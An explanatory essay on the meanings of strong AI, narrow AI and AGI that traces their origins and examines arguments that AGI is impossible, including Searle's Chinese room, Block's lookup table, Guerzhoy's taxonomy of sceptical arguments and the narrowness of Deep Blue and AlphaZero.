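# Strong AI, narrow AI and artificial general intelligence: what the terms mean and how they bear on claims that AGI is impossible

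## The terms, their origins and the parts of an impossibility argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that is competent over a wide range of tasks. Its opposite, narrow AI, is a system such as a chess engine that is competent at only one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. Researchers disagree about how wide the range must be for a machine to count as AGI, how well the machine must perform, and whether it must be able to learn new skills or may have them from the start. "Strong AI" is an older phrase from philosophy for a thesis, not a type of machine. The thesis is that a suitably programmed computer has a mind in virtue of its program.

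Many writers treat these phrases as synonyms. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a text on the Marine Corps University website, equates AGI with superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the human one, and in the next sentence gives "strong AI" in brackets as another name for AGI.

This habit confuses much of the dispute over whether AGI is possible. Suppose a machine drafts contracts, repairs software and draws up a school timetable, each as well as a competent professional. An engineer calls it AGI. A philosopher who holds that running a program is never enough for understanding replies that it is not Strong AI. Both can be right, because the engineer is describing what the machine can do and the philosopher is denying that it understands any of it. Proving the philosopher's claim would therefore not refute the engineer's.

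### Mind, range and level

The terms involve three questions. Does the machine have a mind, meaning does it understand, believe or experience anything? How wide a range of things can it do? How well does it do them compared with humans?

A system's range of abilities and its level of performance can vary independently. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026), an article in *Scientific American*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or are asking whether the system is conscious or has a soul.

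The question about minds is also separate from the other two. In his Chinese room thought experiment, John Searle, the philosopher who introduced the phrase "strong AI", imagined answers as good as a native speaker's and denied that any understanding lay behind them. Even if he was wrong, the case he described is coherent, which is enough to show that "performs like a person" and "has a mind" differ in meaning.

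They might still go together in fact. Perhaps nothing can handle the full range of human work without understanding it. But that claim would need its own argument, because it doesn't follow from what the terms mean.

A machine's range is harder to separate from its level than the calculator example suggests, because nobody can count the tasks a machine can do without first deciding how well it must do them. An early language model has an enormous range if it only has to produce something relevant, but a very small one if it has to do what a paid professional would do. So any claim that a machine is general depends on a level of performance, which is usually unstated.

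### Where the words came from

The idea of a machine with human breadth is older than the abbreviation "AGI". The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote of "general intelligent action" in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture, given in October 1975 and published in March 1976. They meant intelligence of the same scope as we see in human action. In any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the demands of the environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity". They hypothesized that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for such action. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores, builds and alters structures of symbols, and it closely resembles a general-purpose computer. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could turn out false.

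That is a statement about range, with a rough human level attached. It leaves minds out because Newell and Simon held that we can recognise intelligent behaviour by its effects, whether or not a human produces it. But Searle cites a 1963 paper of theirs as claiming that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as humans, and that earlier claim was his target.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in September 1980, distinguishes weak AI from strong AI. Weak AI, to which Searle did not object, holds that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets psychologists state and test their hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI holds that the appropriately programmed computer "really is a mind", that it literally understands things, and that its program therefore explains human cognition.

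Neither definition mentions range or level, so weak AI is different from narrow AI. A very general machine would still be weak AI if psychologists used it only to test their theories. Searle thought that machines could think, and that only machines could, since he counted brains as machines of a very special sort. But he held that running a program was never sufficient by itself for thinking.

The earliest known definition of "artificial general intelligence" comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on arms races that Mark Gubrud (1997) of the University of Maryland wrote for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise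 need a human intelligence. His examples range from organising a mine to planning a battle. The systems need not be modelled on the brain or be "conscious", so the definition sets a level of ability and a range of tasks but leaves open whether the systems have minds.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the phrase. It spread from a second source, which Goertzel (2011) describes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General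 Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper, which he dates to 1997, only some years later. His post gives 2005 as the book's publication year, but Springer's record gives 30 November 2006 for the hardcover and 2007 for the copyright.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, used "strong AI" to mean very nearly what Goertzel meant by AGI, and his writings of 2005 are the usual reference for this usage. Goertzel saw two drawbacks to the term. The natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer he called "a rather strong chess player". Kurzweil avoided the insult by pairing "strong AI" with "narrow AI" instead, which probably helped to blur weak AI into narrow AI. The other drawback was that philosophers already had a use for the phrase "strong AI".

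Goertzel describes Searle's thesis as the rule that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. But that rule is about what behaviour entitles us to believe, whereas the thesis Searle attacked is that the program is what makes the mind. Someone could accept the rule and reject the thesis, for instance by taking fluent conversation as good evidence of a mind but thinking that the hardware produces that mind. We can keep "Strong AI" for the thesis, since "AGI" already covers what Kurzweil wanted to talk about.

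### The form of an impossibility argument

Critics have argued that AGI is impossible on the strength of theorems in logic, of the complexity of the brain, and of the limits on what a machine can learn from examples. The arguments look very different on the page, but they share a skeleton:

- AGI requires X.
- No machine of kind K can have X.
- So AGI is impossible.

X might be understanding, insight into mathematical truth, or the ability to hold an open-ended conversation. K might be digital computers, systems that learn from data, or the language models of a particular year. The premises as written establish only that no machine of kind K can be AGI. The conclusion that AGI is impossible needs a further premise, that every machine anyone could build is of kind K.

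How much such an argument proves depends on the definition of AGI, on the kind of machine, and on the sense of "can".

If X is conscious understanding, whether the premise "AGI requires X" is true depends on how AGI is defined. Gubrud's definition makes the premise false, so the argument fails at its first step. A definition that requires AGI to have a mind makes the premise true, and the argument then depends entirely on the claim about machines. We learn nothing about machines by switching definitions. Critics of AGI seldom mention that a more demanding definition makes it easier to show that machines cannot satisfy it, but also makes that result matter less. A proof that no computer can meet a very demanding definition of AGI would not rule out computers doing every job in Gubrud's mine.

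Impossibility arguments most often overreach in the range of machines they claim to cover. The standard example is Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969), which dealt with a simple kind of neural network. There is a proof that the single-layer version cannot represent certain functions, but many readers drew a conclusion about neural networks in general. Guerzhoy (2026) observes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that this broad reading is a different sort of claim, namely that networks of this family, even with several layers, could not represent more complex functions at a practical size. The theorem does not support this conjecture about size, though it was treated as if the proof covered it.

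Searle's argument also restricts K. It concerns only what a machine has purely by running a program, and he allowed that a machine with the causal powers of a brain would think. Someone who cites him to show that no artefact could ever have a mind enlarges K without saying so.

### Algorithms, Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

Explaining this sense of "can" requires a little theory. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that someone could follow without insight or judgement, like the method for long division. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an idealised device for carrying out such instructions. In Newell and Simon's summary, a Turing machine has an unbounded tape that holds symbols, such as noughts and ones, and a control unit with a finite number of states. At each step the machine reads the symbol in front of it. That symbol and the machine's current state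 determine everything it does next: what it writes, which way it moves along the tape, and which state it enters.

This simple model can perform any computation an ordinary computer can, though the time and memory required may differ greatly. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it. The universal machine is the theoretical forerunner of the computer that runs whatever software its owner installs. The model can also be used to prove that there are tasks no Turing machine can perform.

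Two logicians, Emil Post and Alonzo Church, developed their own accounts of mechanical procedure at about the same time, from quite different starting points, and their accounts and Turing's soon proved equivalent. This equivalence is much of the evidence for the Church–Turing thesis, which is that a Turing machine can compute whatever any algorithm can compute. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "exact instructions that someone could follow" is an informal notion, and no one can prove that an informal notion is equivalent to a formal one. Hardly anyone doubts the thesis. If it holds, a proof that no Turing machine can do some task rules the task out for every program on every digital computer, including ones not yet invented.

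The thesis does not address whether a brain works by algorithm. Newell and Simon mention a separate argument, often made from physical determinism, that a universal machine can carry out any realisable computation, "provided that it is specified". A sceptic could reply that what a mind does may not be a Turing-machine computation, or that it may be one for which nobody could ever write the specification.

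### What "impossible" can mean

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, presented his taxonomy of sceptical arguments at a workshop in 2026. It sorts the arguments by the kind of limit they invoke and covers only autoregressive language models, which generate text one piece at a time. The sceptics deny that these models can achieve what he calls "human-level language generation". The taxonomy's headings can also be applied to arguments about AGI more widely, with some adjustment.

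A contradiction is the most final kind of impossibility. For example, no one can write a chess program that beats every chess program, including itself, however good the hardware. Guerzhoy has no heading for plain contradiction, and the closest is what he calls a category error. This is the claim that producing human-level language is fundamentally not a computational process, so that asking a computer to do it is like asking what the number seven weighs. Under this heading he puts a well-known argument by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who wrote in 2020 that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". He finds that such arguments can be classified but are hard to state in any precise mathematical form, so a theorem is unlikely to settle them.

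A task is uncomputable if no algorithm can perform it, even with unlimited time and memory. The standard example is the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. No algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input. The physicist Roger Penrose makes an argument of this kind when he uses Gödel's theorem to argue that human mathematicians can do something no Turing machine can.

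A task is intractable if an algorithm for it exists but the computation required grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. For example, a driver who wants the shortest round trip through twenty towns could compare every possible order, but there are about 60 million billion. Ten more towns multiply that number by over 70 million million. Cleverer methods do far better, but no known method stays practical on every map as the number of towns grows. Guerzhoy puts the philosopher Jerry Fodor in this category because Fodor argued that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out what an event changes and what it leaves alone.

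Intractability is an unreliable basis for judging whether AGI is possible. The standard results concern the worst case, which a route-planning machine may never meet, and a route two per cent too long may be good enough. People also rely on approximations. Guerzhoy classifies Fodor's argument as a "may be" for much the same reason, since Fodor does not claim that people always solve the exact problem.

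Other tasks take little computation to perform but are impossible to learn from any amount of data that someone could collect. For example, a table filled in at random could determine whether a lamp is on for each setting of forty switches. The table has about a trillion entries and fits on an ordinary disk, so a machine that holds it can answer at once. A learner that sees only examples must see nearly all the settings, because those it has seen carry no information about the others. Human language is obviously more regular than that, but whether it is regular enough for a particular learner is an open question. Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2024 that learning human-like behaviour from data is infeasible, and offered a proof. Guerzhoy, who has published a rebuttal, regards their argument as the paradigm of its type.

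Another limit depends only on the choice of K. A design may be unable to represent the required function, however long anyone trains it. For example, an n-gram model, which picks each word by looking at a fixed number of preceding words, cannot add two whole numbers of arbitrary length. Guerzhoy reads critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" as likening them to n-gram models, and so as claiming a limit of this kind. Their argument depends entirely on that comparison, so they have to show that it holds.

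The weakest claim is that something lies beyond present methods, as powered flight did in 1850. Such a claim can be true when it is made and false later. For example, Bender and Koller noticed that GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, gave wrong completions for "Three plus five equals", and concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they argued, beyond any pure language model. Their conclusion about GPT-2 was an observation, but extending it to every pure language model made it a claim in principle, and the success of GPT-3, a larger model of the same design, counted against that claim within the year. Guerzhoy places such reasoning in an in-between category because it sounds like a report on current systems but, if correct, would establish a fundamental limit that nobody has shown to exist.

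He also splits the claims about computability and tractability in two, according to whether the critic says "is" or "may be". The distinction matters because the claim that human-level language is uncomputable needs a proof, while the claim that it may be uncomputable is a suspicion and can support only the conclusion that AGI may be impossible.

A surprisingly large number of the arguments Guerzhoy sorted are about learning, including several that sound more drastic. One example is Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world, which seems to be about what such systems are. Mathematical results suggest that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, presumably including a world model, so the remaining question is whether they can acquire one from text. If Guerzhoy is right, much current scepticism claims only that a system cannot learn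 something from a given amount and kind of data, and an advocate of AGI can answer by changing the data or the learner.

Some of Guerzhoy's sorting is open to dispute. He puts Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark, that the Analytical Engine could do only what we know how to order it to do, under uncomputability, reasoning that Charles Babbage's planned machine was equivalent to a Turing machine. But Lovelace seems to have been talking about who supplies the ideas, not which functions have algorithms. Guerzhoy concedes that his sorting loses nuance and that "human-level language generation" is hard to define. He suggests one possible standard, text that even experts could not tell from a person's in any setting, but adds that not every sceptic would accept it.

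His most ambitious point concerns arguments from intractability and unlearnability, which rely on a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. The conjecture is roughly that for some problems, checking a proposed answer is easy but finding one is not. Most computer scientists believe it, but no one has proved it. Guerzhoy supposes that physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human language, and that producing such creatures is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks it clearly better to doubt P ≠ NP, an unpopular position that some computer scientists do hold. A sceptic who accepts that people are physical and takes P ≠ NP for granted may therefore be begging the question.

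This counts against the claim that no physical process could produce human-level language with feasible resources. It counts much less against the claim that engineers cannot do it. Evolution had a planet and some four billion years, so the existence of people shows at most that the resources needed are no greater than that.

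## Strong AI as a claim about minds

In his argument against Strong AI, Searle allows the machine all the computing power and data it needs, supposes that its answers are flawless, and still denies that it understands anything.

Searle's immediate target was a set of programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader will answer that he didn't. Schank's programs could answer too, because they contained a "script", information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used them to test both claims of Strong AI, about understanding and about explanation, though he adds in a note that Schank himself may hold neither. He meant the argument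 to cover any simulation of human thought on a Turing machine, so it doesn't depend on the details of Schank's work.

Searle agreed with his critics that understanding comes in many degrees and kinds, but he needed only the clear cases. He understood English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, while his car and his adding machine understood nothing. He claimed that a programmed computer also understands nothing. In his terms, it lacks intentionality, the feature of beliefs and desires that makes them about something, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather.

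### The Chinese room

Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and might not even be able to tell Chinese writing from meaningless squiggles. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules by looking only at the shapes of the symbols. A third batch arrives with more English rules, which he follows to work out which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he passes back "answers" and the English rules "the program".

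In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. People outside also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers just as well. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. In answering the Chinese questions he does everything the computer does, so if running the program gives him no understanding of Chinese, it gives the computer none either.

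The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses the reasoning to roughly this:

- If Strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
- Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
- So Strong AI is false.

Searle was more cautious about the claim that programs explain human understanding. He had not ruled out that people run some kind of program when they understand English, but he thought nobody had given any reason to believe they do.

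### Form and content

A single imaginary case can mislead, and Searle later gave a general argument that doesn't need the room:

- Programs are formal.
- Minds have contents.
- Form alone does not suffice for content.
- So no program is sufficient by itself for a mind.

A program is formal in the sense that it specifies operations on symbols by their shape alone, regardless of what the symbols stand for or what carries out the operations. Searle cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. A belief, by contrast, is defined by what it is about. The belief that it is raining has no particular shape, and people can express it in any language.

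The argument depends mostly on the claim that form does not suffice for content. SIUE's *Searle*, an outline on the website of Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, treats this claim as a logical truth because one system of symbols can be interpreted in endlessly many ways. For example, a column of tally marks could record goals scored or days in prison, and the marks alone don't determine which.

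### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

The systems reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man in the room doesn't. He is only one component, like a computer's central processor, and the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols are others. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and the symbols and do the calculations in his head. He could then leave the room with the whole system inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle adds that if the right inputs and outputs, with a program between them, were enough for understanding, we would have to say that his stomach understands too, since at some level of description it also processes information.

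The step from "the man does not understand" to "nothing in the man understands" is doubtful. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve equations we could not solve ourselves, which lets us catch a cricket ball. The philosopher David Cole proposes asking the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The replies would not express Searle's memories or opinions, so if they express anyone's, they express those of a second mind in his head.

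Searle replies that the supposed second mind knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", but this assumes what is in dispute. His critics do the same, because their only evidence for the second mind is that it answers well, and Searle had asked whether answering well is enough to show understanding. So the thought experiment does not prove that nothing in the room understands Chinese. This exchange does not refute his general argument, though, because pointing to a larger system does not explain how its symbols come to mean anything.

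Supporters of the robot reply try to supply that explanation by putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that it could learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. (Whether a machine needs a body to be general is a separate question.) Searle replies that this concedes his point, since it adds something to the program. He also thinks the addition would not help. If he sat inside the robot's head, the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols, and some of the symbols he sent out would move the robot's legs without his knowing it.

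Jerry Fodor agreed in 1980 that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs, but he thought Searle was wrong about the robot. A man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a camera and a word, but that doesn't mean every link is wrong, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right one was. He therefore rejected Strong AI in Searle's strict sense while allowing that a computer could think because of its program together with its connections to the world. Someone trying to build a thinking machine could accept this view and lose very little.

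The brain-simulator reply is an objection to the claim that form does not suffice for content. In it, a program reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. If the machine doesn't understand the story, the objection goes, then neither does the speaker. Searle responds by replacing the computer with a man who follows a rulebook to open and close valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

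As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the argument now rests on our feeling that plumbing can't understand things, and no longer on what Searle would notice from the inside. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland doubt that such feelings are any guide to a system as complex as a brain. They imagine someone who waves a magnet about, sees no light, and concludes that the electromagnetic theory of light is false. They also point out that no single neuron understands English, though the whole brain does.

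A harder case for Searle involves Otto, a patient whose neurons fail one at a time. Surgeons replace each with an artificial neuron that Searle operates by radio from his room. Each replacement does exactly what the old neuron did, so Otto goes on talking as before. Searle's view seems to imply that Otto's words will at some point stop meaning anything, although Otto will keep insisting that they mean something. It is hard to say when or why the meaning would disappear, though the implication is not a contradiction.

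The philosopher Margaret Boden also rejects the premise that programs are purely formal, because a program makes a machine do things when it runs. Searle answers that whatever else a particular machine causes isn't part of the program, since the same program could run on stones or water pipes. This defends the premise but also shows that it covers only the program. A working computer is a physical object with causal powers of its own, and the premises don't settle whether those powers could produce a mind.

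### What follows if Searle is right

Searle's argument does not limit how well a machine could perform. He assumes in the example that the answers are perfect, and he says that his adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality". He accepts that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, we would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind, until we learned that it was running a program. But he assumes such performance for the sake of argument and doesn't show that it is possible, so the room is not evidence about how well machines will perform.

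He also leaves open what a thinking machine might be made of. Martians, he says, might have minds even though their brains are made of different stuff. Whether another chemistry could produce a mind is, he thinks, an empirical question, like whether something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis. Some of his critics replied that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal powers the brain turns out to need, and that this would be artificial intelligence. Searle said he had no real objection, except that this changed the subject from the original, precise claim that mental processes are computations on formal symbols.

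Searle's conclusion therefore rules out AGI only if the definition of AGI includes understanding or consciousness. Even then, it rules out only a machine that is supposed to have a mind purely because of its program. A machine with general intelligence that also had the causal powers needed to produce a mind would satisfy the definition.

Searle's 1980 argument is about understanding, which is not interchangeable with consciousness. In 2010 he described its conclusion as the claim that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this shift. Someone who separates understanding from consciousness might hold that a program could understand Chinese without feeling anything, or that a robot could have roughly a dog's consciousness without understanding any language.

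### The four combinations of mind and generality

If having a mind and having a wide range of abilities are different properties, there should be four possible cases.

| | Wide range | Narrow range |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a mind** | A human | A mouse |
| **Has no mind** | A machine that can do most professional work and experiences nothing | A pocket calculator |

Humans have both properties. Hardly anyone credits a calculator with a mind, though John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Searle replied that this, if true, would defeat Strong AI's claim to be a science of the mind. If a thermostat has beliefs in the same sense as children do, then minds are everywhere, and Strong AI can't explain what distinguishes a child from a thermostat.

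A mouse is narrow only by the standard of human work. It can find food, raise young and avoid cats, which no chess program can do, but it couldn't do any of the tasks in an office. Searle's reasons for thinking that apes and dogs have minds also apply to mice. We can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and we can see that they are made of much the same stuff as we are. So an animal can evidently have a mind without having the human range of abilities. A mouse also has a mind in the sense of having experiences, but not in the sense of understanding language.

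People disagree about whether any system could be general without having experience, which is the remaining position. On Searle's view, any computer whose range of abilities came entirely from its program would belong there. Language models are the nearest existing candidates. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, describes a split among those who believe that the models have passed the test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a person in typed conversation. Some infer that the models show signs of intelligence, while others say that they are still not intelligent, as Searle would have predicted. Nonzero's newsletter article *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues instead that such models fatally undermine the Chinese room argument. Their success alone can't do that, because Searle had already granted that a program could give perfect answers. A case against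 him would have to show how the models' inner workings give their symbols meaning.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that a machine could behave intelligently without having intelligence, by which he meant thought or reason. Behaviour is a tempting test because nobody can observe a machine's experiences directly. The most careful behavioural definition Block could formulate was that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

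Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. The number of strings of sentences that anyone could type in that time is vast but finite. Suppose also that a large and clever team lists every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep the personality consistent, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up.

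Every reply is sensible, but Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine with a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We stop admiring the man when we learn how he did it, which suggests that our ordinary idea of intelligence is partly about how a performance is produced.

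The machine is impractical. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour of conversation contains about a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He says this doesn't matter because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

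The number matters for judging real machines, because nobody can build the full table unless matter turns out to be infinitely divisible, a possibility Block raises. A real machine that keeps up a long and unpredictable conversation must therefore work some other way, so its behaviour is still evidence about its inner workings even if it doesn't define intelligence. The strength of this evidence depends on the length and difficulty of the test. Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, fooled people in short exchanges, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block thought that a modest table combined with such tricks might do as well in a test as most people would.

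The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested repairing the behavioural standard by counting sensible behaviour as intelligence only if the system avoids a search that grows exponentially. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later paper, objects more directly that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. If that is right, a behavioural standard could survive, but it would have to require more than sensible replies.

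Block disagreed with Searle's conclusion. He was one of the first to argue for the systems reply, and he held that some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent. He thought the table isn't intelligent because its processing is too simple, although he admitted that he couldn't say exactly what "richness" it lacked. He could therefore accept a better program as intelligent, whereas Searle held that no program is enough by itself.

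The table is also a problem for definitions of AGI that consider only what a system can do. Block extends the idea to a robot whose senses have limited resolution. Only finitely many sequences of sensations can reach it in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a suitable action for each. The robot would match every human capacity for behaviour without working anything out. Anyone who denies that it is AGI must add a condition to the definition about how a system produces its behaviour, and that condition need not mention consciousness.

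### "Strong AI" as another name for AGI

Current reference pages run these questions together. IBM's *What is strong AI?* gives AGI as another name for strong AI, and describes it as having "intelligence and self-awareness equal to those of humans" together with the ability to solve an unlimited range of problems. It gives narrow AI as another name for weak AI. The same page presents the Chinese room as Searle's case that computers could never understand or think. EBSCO's *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)* uses the same pairs of synonyms. A reader who trusts such pages could easily reason as follows:

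- Searle showed that strong AI is impossible.
- Strong AI is another name for AGI.
- So AGI is impossible.

The inference is invalid even if Searle's argument is sound, because the first line uses "strong AI" for the thesis that a program is sufficient for a mind, and the second uses it for a machine with a wide range of abilities. The same mistake can also lead people to attribute minds to machines. Someone might see a system do well at every professional examination, call it AGI, remember that AGI is strong AI, and conclude that the system is conscious.

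The term "weak AI" is similarly confusing. Searle used it for the view that computers are tools for studying the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains it as the view that computers only simulate thought, while IBM applies it to systems that do a single kind of task. A machine that only simulates understanding need not be narrow, because it could do so in fields as different as law, medicine and plumbing. A critic who mixes these meanings can wrongly argue that a machine that merely simulates understanding is weak AI and must therefore be narrow.

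IBM contradicts itself on whether strong AI and AGI are the same thing. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* warns that the terms "are not mere synonyms", and that strong AI is not explicitly about performance on tasks. It plausibly attributes the confusion to the fact that people usually take consciousness to be either a prerequisite or a consequence of general intelligence.

### The view that intelligence requires understanding

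Some people hold that intelligence is a matter of understanding, and that a machine without understanding only simulates intelligence, however well it performs. They are not confusing the terms. Searle remarks that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, and he asks why a simulation of understanding should understand. Block's chess cheat lends the view some support, because we refuse to call the cheat's performance intelligent once we know how it was produced.

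This is a defensible use of the word, and under it a general machine without understanding would not be AGI, whatever it could do. But the comparison with rain works better for some activities than for others, depending on whether we want the result or the state of mind behind it. A simulated storm leaves the ground dry, whereas a contract drafted without understanding can still bind the people who sign it. Sympathy is closer to the rain case, because sympathy without feeling is arguably not sympathy at all.

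Another version of the view is the empirical claim that wide-ranging performance in fact requires understanding. The Chinese room can't support this claim, because it describes perfect performance without understanding. Evolution may offer a better argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if creatures that understood behaved exactly like creatures that only seemed to, predators and mates could not have told them apart, and natural selection could not have favoured understanding for its own sake. So anyone who believes that understanding evolved because it was useful has some reason to doubt that the room could answer as well as Searle supposes. This doubt is not decisive, because brains may have had only one way to produce such behaviour, which brought understanding with it, and engineers may have other ways.

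## Narrow AI and how to tell narrow from general

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) gives three early examples of narrow AI. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. SYSTRAN translated text, and IBM's Deep Blue played chess. None of them could do anything else, and hardly anyone disputes that they were narrow. People disagree about whether language models are narrow, often because they apply the word to different things.

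### Range and level

Ray Kurzweil's 2005 definition of narrow AI covers systems that perform a specific function "at human levels or better". Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that, under this definition, a narrow system can beat humans at its task and still rank below them, because humans can do so much else. A pocket calculator is the clearest example. Adding a thousand digits to its capacity would make it a better calculator but wouldn't widen the range of tasks it can do.

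Early language models had the opposite profile. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was unreliable at almost everything, but Gwern's *scaling hypothesis* lists arithmetic, translation, anagrams and college entrance test analogies among the tasks it could attempt after being trained only to predict the next word. Once the standard for completing a task is set, far exceeding it on one task doesn't widen the range of tasks a system can do.

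Many discussions nevertheless place narrow AI, human-level AGI and superintelligence on a single scale. A calculator has no sensible place on it, because it is better than us at arithmetic and worse at everything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect capable AI systems to keep mixing superhuman and subhuman abilities, even within one field. If they are right, neither a silly mistake nor a high score on an IQ test shows whether a system has general intelligence. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, from *Position* (2023), grade performance and generality separately for a similar reason.

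### Four things that "narrow" can describe

The word can apply to any of these:

- **The training objective**: what the system's training rewarded.
- **The method**: the algorithm and design, including any knowledge that people built in by hand.
- **The range**: the tasks the finished system can do.
- **The ability to acquire new tasks**: what it can take up after its builders have finished.

Deep Blue was narrow in all four senses. Chess programs of its type score a position by adding up weighted features that experts chose, such as pawn structure and king safety. They search ahead through possible moves, skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice. The same search method can work for other games, and the best shogi (Japanese chess) programs once relied on it too, but people had to supply the knowledge of each game.

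AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, learned that knowledge for itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random play with only the rules. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. A search uses both to look ahead and arrives at its own preferences among the moves, π. When the game ends with a result z (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

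(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search produces, and the third keeps the parameters small. The formula has no terms specific to chess. The game affects it only through its rules, which determine the legal moves and the final score.

Silver and colleagues used this method for chess, shogi and Go with the same settings, except for the random noise that encourages exploration, which they scaled to the usual number of legal moves. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, and then lost none of a hundred games against it. But they trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, notes that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. So whether AlphaZero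 is narrow depends partly on whether the name means the learning algorithm or one of the networks it produced. Even the algorithm needs exact rules and a final score, which a task like drafting a contract doesn't have.

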